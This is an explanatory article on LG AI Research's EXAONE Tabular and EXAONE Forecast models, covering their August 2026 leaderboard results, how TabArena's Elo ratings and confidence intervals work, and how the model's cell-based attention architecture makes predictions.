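# LG's EXAONE Tabular and EXAONE Forecast: the August 2026 leaderboard results and what they show

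## What did LG announce, and what kinds of model are these?

On 7 August 2026, LG AI Research, the AI institute of South Korea's LG Group, announced that two of its prediction models had taken first place on public leaderboards, which rank models by their results on the same datasets. EXAONE Tabular fills in an unknown column of a table, and EXAONE Forecast predicts how a quantity will change over time.

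The Asia Business Daily's *LG's 'EXAONE' Tops Global Industry-Specialized AI for Tabular and Time Series Data* reports that EXAONE Tabular scored 1,760 on TabArena, a leaderboard for tables, against 1,749 for TabFM, which Google had released five weeks earlier. The scores are Elo ratings, which come from pairwise wins and losses, so only the 11-point difference has meaning. On GIFT-Eval, a forecasting leaderboard from the software company Salesforce, EXAONE Forecast came first in the zero-shot category, for models not trained on the test datasets. It came second in a category for "agentic" AI, which the newspaper describes as a measure of work automation. *LG 엑사원, 구글·알리바바 제쳐…산업특화 AI '속도'* (2026), from the Korean outlet NewsTomato, describes the same category as AI that analyses data and makes forecasts by itself. The two rivals named in the reports are Google and Alibaba.

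The reports differ on what the score of 1,760 measures. ZDNet Korea's report, *'산업 특화' LG 엑사원, 구글·알리바바 앞섰다* (이, 2026), is the most exact. It says the first place is for predicting categories, both where there are two (normal or defective) and where there are three or more. The Asia Business Daily and NewsTomato also limit it to categories. The body of iNews24's report, *LG '엑사원', 산업 데이터 예측 세계 1위⋯구글·알리바바 제쳐* (황, 2026), does the same, although its subheading speaks of first place in table prediction overall. The Investor's short English version gives the two scores without mentioning categories. Its readers would conclude that LG's model beats Google's on tables in general, but the score excludes every task whose answer is a number.

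### Tables and time series

Tabular data is data in rows and columns, where each row is one case and each column one measured property. A battery factory's inspection records are a typical example, and one close to LG's own plans. With invented numbers, they might look like this:

| Cell | Voltage (V) | Resistance (mΩ) | Thickness (mm) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.68 | 21 | 11.9 | pass |
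| B | 3.67 | 22 | missing | pass |
| C | 3.59 | 34 | 12.4 | fail |
| D | 3.61 | 31 | 12.2 | ? |

Predicting whether cell D will pass is classification, because the answer is a category. If the last column instead held the number of charging cycles each cell survived, predicting it would be regression, because the answer would be a number. TabArena has 38 classification datasets and 13 regression datasets, each with between 700 and 150,000 rows, according to *Introducing TabFM*, Google's announcement of its model (Kong and Das, 2026).

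A time series is a list of values of one quantity, recorded in order, such as the number of air conditioners a company sold each month. The forecaster's task is to continue the list. Unlike the rows of battery cells, which could be shuffled without losing anything, the monthly sales figures would be useless for a forecast if they were out of order.

### Why boosted trees led for so long

For most of the past decade, the usual tool for making predictions from tables was the gradient-boosted tree. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, each about one column, such as whether the resistance is above 30 and, if so, whether the voltage is below 3.6. One small tree predicts poorly, so boosting trains many in sequence, each on the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the three best-known programs that do this.

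Neural networks had become the main approach to image and language work, but they did worse than tree-based models on tables. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared the two kinds of model on 45 datasets, trying about 400 settings of each model on each dataset. With training sets of up to 10,000 rows, the tree-based models performed better no matter how many settings were tried.

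They then altered the data to see what closed or widened the gap. When they smoothed the training labels to remove abrupt patterns, the trees lost much of their accuracy and the networks hardly any, apparently because the networks had not been picking up those patterns. Real tables are full of them. For example, a cell may be fine up to some resistance and faulty just above it, and a yes-or-no question can capture that jump. Useless columns were a second cause of the gap. Grinsztajn and colleagues could delete up to half the columns, least important first, with little effect on a boosted tree, which suggests that much of a typical table carries no information. Such columns did more damage to ordinary networks, which blend all the columns from the start, than to trees, which examine one column at a time.

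Trees also cope well with missing values and with columns on very different scales, as Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) point out in *TabFM*, Google's technical paper. They object that trees require starting again with every new dataset. An analyst can run a boosted tree with default settings, but the best results come from a tuned and ensembled version, which is made by trying many settings on that dataset and combining the best models. In the TabArena figures reprinted in LG AI Research's model card, *EXAONE Tabular*, tuned and ensembled CatBoost takes a median of 1,346 seconds of training per 1,000 rows, while EXAONE Tabular takes under 6 at its default settings. The comparison somewhat favors EXAONE Tabular, since most of CatBoost's time is spent on the search. Grinsztajn and colleagues had listed speed among the advantages of trees.

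### What a foundation model does instead

A foundation model is one that its developer trains once, on very broad data, and users then apply to many tasks. Its parameters, the numbers inside the model that fix its behaviour, are set before it receives a user's table, whereas a boosted tree learns its parameters from that table. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026), which applies TabFM to economic data, treats reusing the same parameters across tasks as the entire basis for calling a model a foundation model.

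The model still uses the user's table as input. In the battery example, cells A, B and C are the support rows, whose labels the model receives as examples, and D is the query row. The model processes all four rows together and returns a probability that D will pass. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's parameters. The term "zero-shot" can therefore mislead when applied to tables, because the model receives examples from the dataset even though it was not trained on it. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) notes that accuracy depends heavily on how many examples the model gets.

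It is not obvious that a network could learn to do this for tables it has never seen. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, showed how, and their recipe is the ancestor of both LG's model and Google's. They trained on artificial tables, which they generated from structural causal models. A structural causal model is a graph of variables in which each variable is computed from its causes plus some random noise:

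$$z_i = f_i(\text{causes of } z_i,\ \epsilon_i)$$

The program draws a random graph of variables linked by random functions, picks some variables as columns and one as the label, and generates rows. It then hides some labels, and the network predicts them from the remaining rows. After each batch of tables, training adjusts the network's parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the true hidden labels. Hollmann and colleagues repeated this for 18,000 batches of 512 tables, about nine million tables, which took 20 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors.

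What comes out is an approximation to a calculation from Bayesian statistics. Write $D$ for the support rows, $x$ for the query row, $y$ for its label, and $\phi$ for one possible mechanism that could have produced the data. The network's output approximates

$$p(y \mid x, D) \propto \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(D \mid \phi)\, p(\phi)\, d\phi$$

The formula averages the predictions for the query row from every mechanism the generator could have produced. It weights each prediction by how well the mechanism fits the support rows and by $p(\phi)$, how common the mechanism was in the artificial data. Computing this directly would be infeasible, but the trained network approximates it in a single pass. The weak point is $p(\phi)$, which is a poor basis for the weighting if real factory data comes from mechanisms unlike anything in the generator. Hollmann and colleagues acknowledge that performance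 depends crucially on the choice of $p(\phi)$.

EXAONE Tabular follows the same approach with its own generator and its own network design, the Cross-axis Summary Transformer (CAST). *Rediscovering the Value of Field Data* (Eo, 2026), LG's own article on the model, says that LG trained it without any real data. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, told the press that the results proved the value of data accumulated in manufacturing and other Korean industries, but the TabArena result cannot prove this because no such data went into the model. His claim is slightly better supported for EXAONE Forecast, which LG trained on real series as well as simulated ones. However, 이 lists fields such as sales, energy and transport, and does not say that any of the data came from LG's factories.

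A foundation model for forecasting applies the same idea to time series. Traditionally, a company would build one system to forecast air conditioner sales and another to forecast the price of lithium. EXAONE Forecast can take the past values of either and predict the next ones, without training on that series. Google's earlier forecasting model, TimesFM, works the same way, and Kong and Das describe TabFM as extending this "zero-shot" approach to tables.

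### Why these are not language models

EXAONE is LG's name for a family of AI models, the best known of which are language models like those behind chatbots. One week before the August announcement, LG AI Research released K-EXAONE 2.0, a language model with 750 billion parameters, about 36,000 times as many as the 20.8 million in EXAONE Tabular's classification model. The shared name has caused confusion. *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models* (Nam, 2026), an article in the Korea Times, covers EXAONE Tabular in a discussion of expert models "based on" the EXAONE language model. This is wrong for EXAONE Tabular, which LG trained from scratch on artificial tables, not on text.

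A language model can take a table as text, but it predicts poorly from it. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the training and test rows of small classification datasets as comma-separated text and did not let it run code. It averaged 0.42 across eleven datasets, on a scale where 0 means always guessing the most common class and 1 means matching the best of eight older methods.

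The problem was the number of columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki randomly blended each table's columns into a smaller or larger set of new ones. As the number of columns grew, all eight older methods held steady or improved, while the language model got worse. From about 16 columns, it did no better than guessing on most of the datasets. It could read the columns, since it found and copied the answer when the researchers put it in one column among as many as 60 others. But it could not combine many columns, and the researchers do not know why.

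They tested mainly one language model, and only without tools. With tools, a language model can write code to fit a boosted tree. It can also help a table model. Kong and colleagues got their highest TabArena scores by having Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash write data-preparation code for TabFM.

### From TabPFN to TabFM

TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues published in July 2022, was the first widely known model of this kind. It clearly beat boosted trees on 18 small datasets, which had at most 1,000 training rows, 100 purely numerical columns with no missing values, and 10 classes. A study by Grinsztajn and colleagues, published the same month, found trees still ahead on larger tables. Later versions of TabPFN added regression and handled bigger tables, and TabICL (2025) extended the range further. Many more models appeared in 2026, and *TabGift* (2026) lists TabFM, EXAONE, Mitra-2, LimiX and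 Xiaomi-TabLDM among the newcomers. By then the best foundation models had overtaken boosted trees on TabArena. In the classification scores on LG's model card, TabPFN-3 has 1,635 and TabICLv2 has 1,574, both with default settings, while LightGBM, the best of the three boosted-tree programs, has 1,415 even when tuned and ensembled. Another foundation model, TabSwift, has 1,339, below all three tree programs. Google released TabFM on 30 June 2026, and LG's announcement followed on 7 August. NVIDIA presented its own table model on 29 September, which Qu (2026) describes in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular Sets a New Accuracy-Efficiency Frontier for Tabular Prediction*. In November *TabAbax* (2026) introduced another, which its developers rank just behind TabFM and EXAONE Tabular.

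## How does TabArena produce a score such as 1,760?

TabArena rates each model by how often it beats other models on the same tables. Researchers from Amazon Web Services, the University of Freiburg and several other European institutions launched it in June 2025. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark as "living" because its maintainers keep adding models and correcting faults after publication.

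Some of TabArena's maintainers also build models that compete on it. Lennart Purucker and Frank Hutter helped create TabPFNv2, and David Holzmüller co-authored TabICL. Hutter is also affiliated with Prior Labs, which develops such models. They declare these interests in the paper. The models from LG and Google now rank above both the TabPFN and TabICL families, so the maintainers' conflict of interest is no reason to think that LG's ranking is inflated.

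### Choosing 51 datasets from 1,053

Erickson and colleagues collected datasets with 1,053 distinct names from 13 earlier benchmarks, and two of the researchers checked them by hand. Many were variants of the same dataset. For example, 118 were versions of a set of physics equations. At least 16 were images of handwritten digits or letters converted into rows of numbers, a task for which table models are no longer a sensible choice. Others had fewer than 500 training rows or a licence that prohibited sharing.

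The maintainers also wanted tables where better predictions would be useful to someone. They rejected a 1973 study of fathers' and sons' occupations because its data were collected to test a hypothesis about families. They kept a table of 76,000 records on truck component failures that a manufacturer had released for a prediction contest, even though its column names were anonymous.

The last check removed 68 of the 119 datasets that had passed all the others. It required a table's rows to be "independent and identically distributed" (IID), because TabArena splits each table into training and test rows at random. If the real task is to predict next year's cases from this year's, or patients in a new hospital from those in an old one, a random split makes the test too easy. The remaining 51 datasets have a median of 6,497 rows and 17 columns. LG's first place is based on the 38 classification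 datasets among them, of which 30 have two categories and 8 have three or more.

### One test, and the settings a model may use

TabArena shuffles each table and cuts it into thirds. The model receives two thirds with their labels and predicts the labels of the remaining third, and each third serves as the test once. For EXAONE Tabular, the labelled two thirds are the support rows and the rest are the query rows. TabArena runs this process ten times for each of the 17 datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for each larger one, reshuffling each time, because luck affects results more in small tables. Each dataset therefore has 30 or 9 test splits, for a total of 816, of which 594 are for classification.

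The measure of error depends on the task:

- **Two categories:** one minus the ROC AUC. In the battery example, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty cell gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.
- **Three or more categories:** log loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the true category. A model that gave it 90% loses 0.1, and one that gave it 1% loses 4.6.
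- **Numbers:** root mean squared error, which punishes large misses more than small ones.

The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. A model that gave every faulty cell a 2% risk and every good cell 1% would get a perfect AUC, although its probabilities would be useless for estimating how many cells will fail. Since 30 of the 38 classification datasets use the AUC, a rating of 1,760 mostly reflects how well a model ranks cases.

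Most of the older methods appear on the leaderboard three times, with default settings, tuned, and tuned and ensembled. For tuning, TabArena tries 200 random settings besides the default and tests each by cross-validation within the training rows. The tuned entry uses the best settings found, and the ensembled entry uses a weighted combination of models with different settings. Without ensembling, the three highest-rated single models of 2025, one of which was LightGBM, would all have ranked below CatBoost.

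The scores for EXAONE Tabular and TabFM both use default settings, which can include averaging several predictions. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (Ning, Biloš and colleagues, 2026) reports that TabFM by default averages its predictions over 32 altered versions of each table, and TabPFN-3 over eight.

### From errors to ratings

The Elo system comes from chess, where ratings change after every game. TabArena instead fits all the ratings at once, so the order of the comparisons does not matter. Ning and colleagues describe the procedure in the most detail.

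TabArena first compares every pair of models on every test split. The model with the lower error wins, and a tie counts as half a win for each. Every dataset has equal weight, regardless of its number of splits. If model A beats model B on 20 of 30 splits of a small dataset and on 3 of 9 splits of a large one, its win rate over the two datasets is the average of 67% and 33%, or 50%.

The next step is to find a rating $R$ for every model so that differences in rating predict the win rates as well as possible. The assumed relationship is

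$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss, and equal ratings to an even match. With $w_{ij}$ for the observed win rate of model $i$ against model $j$, the best-fitting ratings satisfy, for every model $i$,

$$\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

The left side is the model's actual record against the whole field, and the right side is the record that the ratings predict. The two sides must be equal in total, but not for each pairing. EXAONE Tabular's higher rating therefore means that it did slightly better than TabFM against all the entries combined, not necessarily that it won more often when the two met.

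These equations contain only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not affect them. To fix the scale, TabArena assigns 1,000 points to a random forest, an older method that averages many independently trained decision trees, with default settings. If a model cannot run on a dataset, TabArena uses this random forest's result instead.

The formula turns LG's figures into expected win rates. The last column multiplies each rate by the 38 classification datasets.

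| EXAONE Tabular (1,760) against | Lead | Expected win rate | Equivalent out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM (1,749) | 11 | 51.6% | 19.6 |
| TabPFN-3 (1,635) | 125 | 67% | 25.6 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled (1,415) | 345 | 88% | 33.4 |
| Random forest, default (1,000) | 760 | 99% | 37.5 |

Two evenly matched models would each be expected to win on 19 of the 38 datasets. EXAONE Tabular's lead over TabFM adds about half a dataset to that expected number, and its lead over LightGBM adds more than 14.

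### Could an 11-point lead be luck?

Suppose that two models are equally good, and that each dataset is a coin toss between them. The standard error of the win rate over 38 datasets is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{38}} \approx 0.08$$

or 8 percentage points. About one time in four, one of the two would win by 23 to 15 or more. The lead implied by 11 Elo points is 1.6 percentage points, a fifth of the standard error. Detecting a difference that small with any confidence would take roughly 4,000 datasets. The calculation is a little harsh, because a dataset with 30 splits can end 16 to 14 and not simply as a win or a loss. But more splits of the same 38 tables cannot show what would happen on other tables.

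TabArena estimates this uncertainty by resampling. It draws 38 times at random from its 38 datasets, allowing repeats, so some datasets appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the ratings again. Erickson and colleagues repeated this 100 times, and the current number is 200, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In an early classification leaderboard, posted by Lennart Purucker as *New LBs*, the intervals extended about 30 points on either side of the score. TabM, a neural network, came first with 1,574 points and an interval from 1,547 to 1,602. AutoGluon, which combines many models, had 1,573.

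The random forest is always set at 1,000 points, so each interval describes a model's distance from the random forest, not from its nearest rival. Two models can have overlapping intervals and still differ reliably if one beats the other by a little on nearly every table. Checking for such a difference requires a test on the models' paired results. Erickson and colleagues ran one on the 2025 models and found that the leaders always formed a group with no statistically significant differences. An 11-point lead doesn't establish whether LG's model or Google's is the better classifier.

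### Why ratings move when models do not

Tuned and ensembled LightGBM had an overall rating of 1,532 in 2025 and 1,410 in the figures that LG AI Research copied from the leaderboard in 2026. The training and prediction times are almost identical in the two tables, which suggests that these are the same stored runs. XGBoost also fell, from 1,446 to 1,357, so LightGBM's lead shrank from 86 points to 53 although neither program seems to have changed.

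The main cause is probably the arrival of new models. A single rating cannot exactly describe a model's results against every opponent, so it is a compromise across all of them, and adding an opponent can change it. For example, if two hypothetical models, A and B, each win half their comparisons with the other, they have equal ratings when no other models are included. If a third model, C, then loses to A 70% of the time and to B 50% of the time, the best-fitting ratings put A about 47 points above B, even though A and B are still even against each other. An 11-point lead could easily come from the choice of opponents.

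That choice partly reflects how the entries happen to be listed. Ning and colleagues list 67 TabArena entries, and LightGBM has three of them, one for each setting. TabPFNv2 also has three, but in each of them the random forest's results replace its own on 18 of the 51 datasets, which can give easy wins to models that run on every dataset.

LG's August announcement gave the scores as 1,760 against 1,749, while its model card gives 1,759 against 1,746. Recalculating the leaderboard could easily produce changes this small, and they don't matter in practice.

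Ratings differ more when other researchers use the same kind of rating with a different set of methods. *TabAbax* rates EXAONE Tabular at 1,246 and TabFM at 1,274, about 500 points below their TabArena classification ratings and in the opposite order. *TILE* (2026), which covers tables containing text, uses TabArena's code but sets the average rating of all methods to 1,000, rather than the random forest's rating. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) rates four versions of one model from 822 to 1,116 on TabArena's classification datasets, and warns against comparing these ratings with its ratings from the full leaderboard.

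TabArena calculates separate ratings for classification, regression and all tasks together. EXAONE Tabular has 1,759 for classification, 1,883 for regression and 1,755 overall. The overall rating is lower than both of the others, so it can't be their average. The classification and regression ratings are based on different datasets and different sets of competing models, and each scale starts at the random forest's performance on its own datasets. The higher regression rating therefore doesn't show that the model is better at regression.

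Ning and colleagues avoid the problem by adding one new model at a time to a fixed list of opponents and reporting only its lead over a baseline rated in the same calculation. A reader of the public leaderboard can do something similar by taking the model's and the baseline's ratings from the same table on the same day.

### What a win leaves out

Elo scores don't depend on the size of a win. In the 2025 results, tuned and ensembled CatBoost had an AUC of 0.883 against XGBoost's 0.862 on a table of employees' access requests at Amazon. On a table of bank customers, their AUCs were 0.870 and 0.866. On any one split, a win by 0.021 counts the same as a win by 0.004. The difference would matter to a company, which might not replace a working system for the smaller gain.

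TabArena therefore also publishes a measure called improvability, the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than that of the model in question:

$$\text{improvability} = \frac{\text{error} - \text{best error}}{\text{error}} \times 100\%$$

If CatBoost is the best model on the Amazon table, XGBoost's improvability there is about 15%. The leaderboard averages improvability over the datasets, and lower is better. Elo and improvability can rank models differently. On the early classification leaderboard, TabICL won less often than the neural network RealMLP, with an Elo rating of 1,530 against 1,552, but its errors were slightly closer to those of the best model, with an improvability of 7.9% against 8.2%.

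*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) reports that the site had five such measures in June 2026, with Elo as the main one and improvability second. Erickson and colleagues warn that a single ranking wrongly makes the lower-ranked models seem unnecessary. In their simulation, a combination of all the models on TabArena beat every individual model.

### Who runs the models, and who checks

Developers normally test their own models. Under the rules that Erickson and colleagues published in 2025, a developer adapts the model to TabArena's software, runs the tests with TabArena's code on any hardware, and submits the results with everything needed to reproduce them. The developer must also declare that they did not misuse the test data or manipulate the results.

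If the developer then asks for verification, the maintainers review the code and rerun a random sample of the splits from different datasets. If the results match, the model joins the main leaderboard. Unverified results go on a separate one. LG AI Research took its figures from the official leaderboard. Under the 2025 rules, a place on the main leaderboard would mean that the maintainers had reproduced some of the 594 classification splits, but not necessarily all.

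Rerunning a model does not always give the same errors. Ning and colleagues repeated Google's TabFM tests on a single NVIDIA processor, with lower numerical precision than Google had used on its own chips. The median difference in error was only 0.22%, but on four classification datasets the error was 14% to 28% lower than in Google's results. On one of the four, they had also changed the number of columns the model could use. They did not test EXAONE Tabular, so it is unknown whether the lower errors would have turned any of TabFM's losses to it into wins.

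Verification also cannot detect whether a developer tried several versions of a model on TabArena and submitted the best. Part of that version's lead will be luck on these particular tables. Ning and colleagues measured this effect when they retrained TabPFN-3 on each dataset. They gained 25 points when they chose among only five training speeds by their TabArena results. When they chose the speed on some datasets and measured the gain on others, it was 21 points. Choosing and measuring on the same datasets had therefore inflated the gain by about 4 points, more than a third of LG's lead over Google.

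## How does EXAONE Tabular make a prediction?

EXAONE Tabular consists of two networks of the same design, a classifier with 20.8 million parameters and a regressor with 21.1 million. The four battery cells can illustrate the steps. A and B passed inspection, C failed, and D is the query row.

### Training on artificial tables

LG's generator, like TabPFN's, builds each table from a structural causal model, and Eo describes the main steps. The generator creates a random graph whose arrows never form a loop, so no variable can be among its own causes. It gives each arrow a mechanism, such as a smooth curve or a rule like those in a decision tree. It also turns some variables into categories, distorts the scales of others, adds noise, and deletes some values to imitate the gaps in real records.

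Suppose, to take a made-up case, that a variable $z_1$ causes two others:

$$z_2 = \tanh(2z_1) + 0.1\,\epsilon_2, \qquad z_3 = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.1\,\epsilon_3 & \text{if } z_1 > 0.5 \\ 0.1\,\epsilon_3 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program could draw $z_1$ a thousand times, compute $z_2$ and $z_3$ each time, and label a row "fail" wherever $z_2 + z_3$ exceeds 1.5. If it leaves out $z_1$, the table contains two correlated columns but not their common cause. Real tables often omit a common cause too. For example, a factory may record the voltage and resistance of its cells but not the humidity that affected both.

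*LimiX-2* (2026), which presents a rival model from Stable AI and Tsinghua University, describes a generator of the same kind in more detail. That generator first draws the size of the table and the type of task, then assembles the graph from small patterns such as chains and common causes. It computes each variable by transforming its causes separately and combining the results with noise. The transformations include small neural networks, decision trees, straight lines and periodic curves. To make a classification task, it cuts a numerical variable into classes at random points, so the tables differ in how many classes they have and how rare some classes are. LG's generator may differ in these details.

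As with TabPFN, the network learns by predicting hidden labels. Gobbi, Atienza and colleagues (2026), in *InducedTFMs*, write the training objective for classifiers of this type in essentially this form:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{query rows}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, D)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over generated tables, $D$ for the support rows, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ for a query row and its true label. The sum adds up the same log loss that TabArena uses when there are three or more categories.

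The average loss falls only if the parameters come to encode a general procedure for working out, from the support rows, which columns matter and how. Memorising the answers to one table does not help with the next, because the next table has different mechanisms.

Training without real tables makes a benchmark result more trustworthy, because the test datasets cannot have leaked into the training data. Developers can still adjust the generator of artificial tables after seeing benchmark scores, but that is a much weaker form of leakage. Artificial tables alone may not give the best accuracy, however. In *FTFM*, Grabocka (2026) trained a model on artificial tables and then on an equal mix of artificial and real ones. The final version had lower errors than the version trained only on artificial tables on 30 of 38 TabArena classification datasets. But the later stages also used larger tables,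 with up to 32,768 rows compared with 1,024 in the first stage, so the real data may not explain the improvement.

### From a table to a grid of vectors

The network represents each cell of the table as a vector, a list of 192 numbers. For battery cell D, one vector starts from the voltage of 3.61, another from the resistance of 31, and a third from the thickness of 12.2. The software accepts only numbers, so users have to replace text such as "line 1" or "supplier B" with numerical codes. The network doesn't receive the column names, so it cannot apply what engineers know about resistance to the resistance column. It has to infer each column's importance from the support rows.

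The grid also has to include the support labels. In Gobbi and colleagues' model, these labels form an extra column, with the same placeholder in every query row. During training, the model also adds each support label to all the other cells in its row.

The vectors then exchange information through attention, the operation at the heart of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. Attention adds to each vector a weighted average of information from others:

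$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{\,q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d}}}, \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The network uses parameters learned in training to compute $q_i$ from the vector $h_i$, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ from the vector $h_j$. The number of entries in $q_i$ is $d$. When $q_i$ and $k_j$ match closely, the weight $a_{ij}$ is large and the updated vector $i$ includes more of $v_j$. EXAONE Tabular runs six of these calculations in parallel, so that each can specialise in different relationships.

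LG's design, the Cross-axis Summary Transformer (CAST), applies attention in two directions:

- **Across columns**, within one row. The vector for D's resistance takes in information from D's voltage and thickness. It can then represent a combination, such as high resistance together with low voltage.
- **Across rows**, within one column. D's resistance of 31 is much closer to C's 34 than to A's 21 or B's 22. C's vector has already absorbed the label "fail" from its own row, so D's vector takes in evidence that D will fail too.

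Each of the model's 12 layers contains both directions, followed by a small network that processes each vector separately. Query rows take information only from support rows, so the prediction for D is the same, apart from tiny rounding differences, whether the factory submits D alone or with a thousand other unlabelled cells.

Experiments on similar models suggest that the 12 layers repeat much the same work. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six table models, not including LG's. They trained a separate output stage for every layer to get a prediction at any depth. Early layers already allowed good predictions, and neighbouring layers mostly held similar vectors. They then built a model that applied a single layer repeatedly. It performed about as well as a six-layer model while using only 20% as many parameters. If EXAONE Tabular behaves the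 same way, most of its layers refine an early prediction.

### Summary tokens and long tables

The "summary" in CAST's name refers to extra vectors, called summary tokens, that do not belong to any cell. LG AI Research's model card lists 3 at the column level and 32 at the row level. Through attention, a summary token collects information from many cells, and the cells can draw on it in turn. In the battery table, a token that summarises the resistance column might come to represent its typical range, which would help the network determine whether 31 is unusual. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown what LG's tokens represent. According to Eo, row and column summaries exchange information only through the cells.

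Long tables create a further problem because the attention weights for each vector must add up to 1. If the score of one relevant support row, the exponent in the formula above, is 5 points higher than every other row's, that row receives 60% of the weight among 100 rows. Among 10,000 rows it receives only 1.5%, because thousands of irrelevant rows share the rest. EXAONE Tabular corrects for this with SSMax, which multiplies the scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of rows. If that factor leaves the 60% at 100 rows unchanged, the relevant row receives 69% among 10,000. LimiX-2 has a similar correction.

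### What the calculation costs

The main cost of attention is computing a weight for every pair of vectors. A table with 1,000 rows and 20 columns has 20,000 cells, so attention between all of them would need $20{,}000^2$, or 400 million, pairs. Working along the two axes needs far fewer:

$$\underbrace{1{,}000 \times 20^2}_{\text{across columns}} + \underbrace{20 \times 1{,}000^2}_{\text{across rows}} = 0.4 \text{ million} + 20 \text{ million} = 20.4 \text{ million}$$

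This is about a twentieth of the full number. The true figure for a layer of EXAONE Tabular differs slightly. LG's model card lists two rounds of attention across columns per layer, which adds 0.4 million pairs. The summary tokens add some more, but query rows do not attend to each other, which removes some.

Nearly all the cost comes from the rows. Grabocka gives the general formula for a layer of this type, with $N$ rows, $M$ columns and vectors of length $D$, as

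$$\Theta(MN^2D + NM^2D + NMD^2)$$

The term with $N^2$ dominates when a table is long, and the last term is for processing each cell separately. TabICL, TabPFN-3 and Google's much larger TabFM avoid much of this computation by compressing each row into a single vector before comparing rows. Comparing rows then takes $N^2$ pairs per layer instead of $MN^2$.

| Pairs per round of attention | 1,000 rows × 20 columns | 10,000 rows × 20 columns |
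|---|---|---|
| Between all cells | 400 million | 40 billion |
| Along rows and columns | 20.4 million | 2 billion |
| Between compressed rows only | 1 million | 100 million |

The last line leaves out the work of compressing the rows, and the vectors for rows are usually longer than those for cells, so the actual saving is less than twentyfold.

### Is it worth keeping the cells separate?

Keeping cells separate predates CAST, although Eo presents it as the main difference from existing models, which "often" compress rows. Grabocka traces alternating attention over rows and columns to a 2022 method for discovering causes, and credits the second version of TabPFN with making it popular for prediction. LimiX and Amazon's Mitra also keep a vector for each cell. LG mainly adds the summary tokens, so its result alone does not show that keeping cells separate is better.

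For a fairer comparison, Gobbi and colleagues rebuilt the designs of TabPFNv2, which keeps the cells separate, and TabICLv2, which compresses rows, and trained both on the same artificial tables in the same order. On TabArena's 38 classification datasets, the cell-based design had an Elo rating of 1,419 and the compressing design 1,280. The cell-based design won 75% of their direct comparisons but took three times as long to predict.

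The improvement was small, though. On the 30 datasets with two categories, the average AUC was 0.843 for the cell-based design and 0.842 for the compressing design. Each design was also trained only once, and briefly. The original TabICLv2, which had its own full training programme, beats the original TabPFNv2 on TabArena, so better training can outweigh this difference in design. Gobbi and colleagues' own model keeps all the cells but passes information between them through a small set of intermediate vectors, so it needs much less computation on long tables. Its rating was 1,309 and it won only 52% of its comparisons with the compressing design, so keeping the cells was not enough to preserve the advantage.

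A more specific benefit may be ignoring useless columns, which are common in real tables. In *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) took 42 real regression datasets and added up to seven meaningless columns for each original one. They made these by shuffling copies of real columns, so the values were realistic but had no connection to the answer. With seven added per original column, the median loss in $R^2$ (the share of variation that a model explains) was 0.071 for TabDPT, which represents whole rows from the start, and 0.001 for TabPFNv2.

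These two models also had different training data. The researchers therefore trained small versions of both designs on identical artificial tasks, in which a known number of columns affected the answer. For such tasks the best possible estimate of column $j$'s effect is

$$\hat{\beta}_j = \lambda\, q_j\, c_j, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ij}\, y_i$$

where $c_j$ measures how closely the column follows the answer in the $n$ support rows, $\lambda$ is a fixed shrinkage factor, and $q_j$ is the probability that the column matters at all. If every column matters, each $q_j$ equals 1 and the estimate is simple. If only a few do, the network has to work out $q_j$ from the support rows, and separate vectors for each column make that easier. When one column in 20 mattered, the whole-row design had a much larger error than the cell-based one. The gap was 0.63 on a scale where the best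 possible prediction has an error of 0 and always predicting 0 has an error of 1. When all 20 mattered, there was almost no gap.

This supports LG's design against models that merge the columns immediately, but not against its main rivals. In the test with meaningless columns, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 were almost as stable as TabPFNv2, although they compress rows later. Processing columns separately for the first few layers seems to provide most of the protection.

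Models of both designs are now among the leaders. LimiX-2, which keeps the cells, has a TabArena classification rating of 1,928 according to its developers, well above EXAONE Tabular's. TabFM, which compresses rows, is rated close to EXAONE Tabular. Grabocka points out that such models also differ in their training data, training budgets, data preparation and ensembling, so we can learn little from their ratings about how much the architecture alone contributes. This also applies to EXAONE Tabular's rating.

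### From vectors to a category

After the last layer, the classifier turns the vectors for each query row into ten scores, one for each class it can handle, and converts the scores into probabilities. For D, the output might be 80% for "fail" and 20% for "pass".

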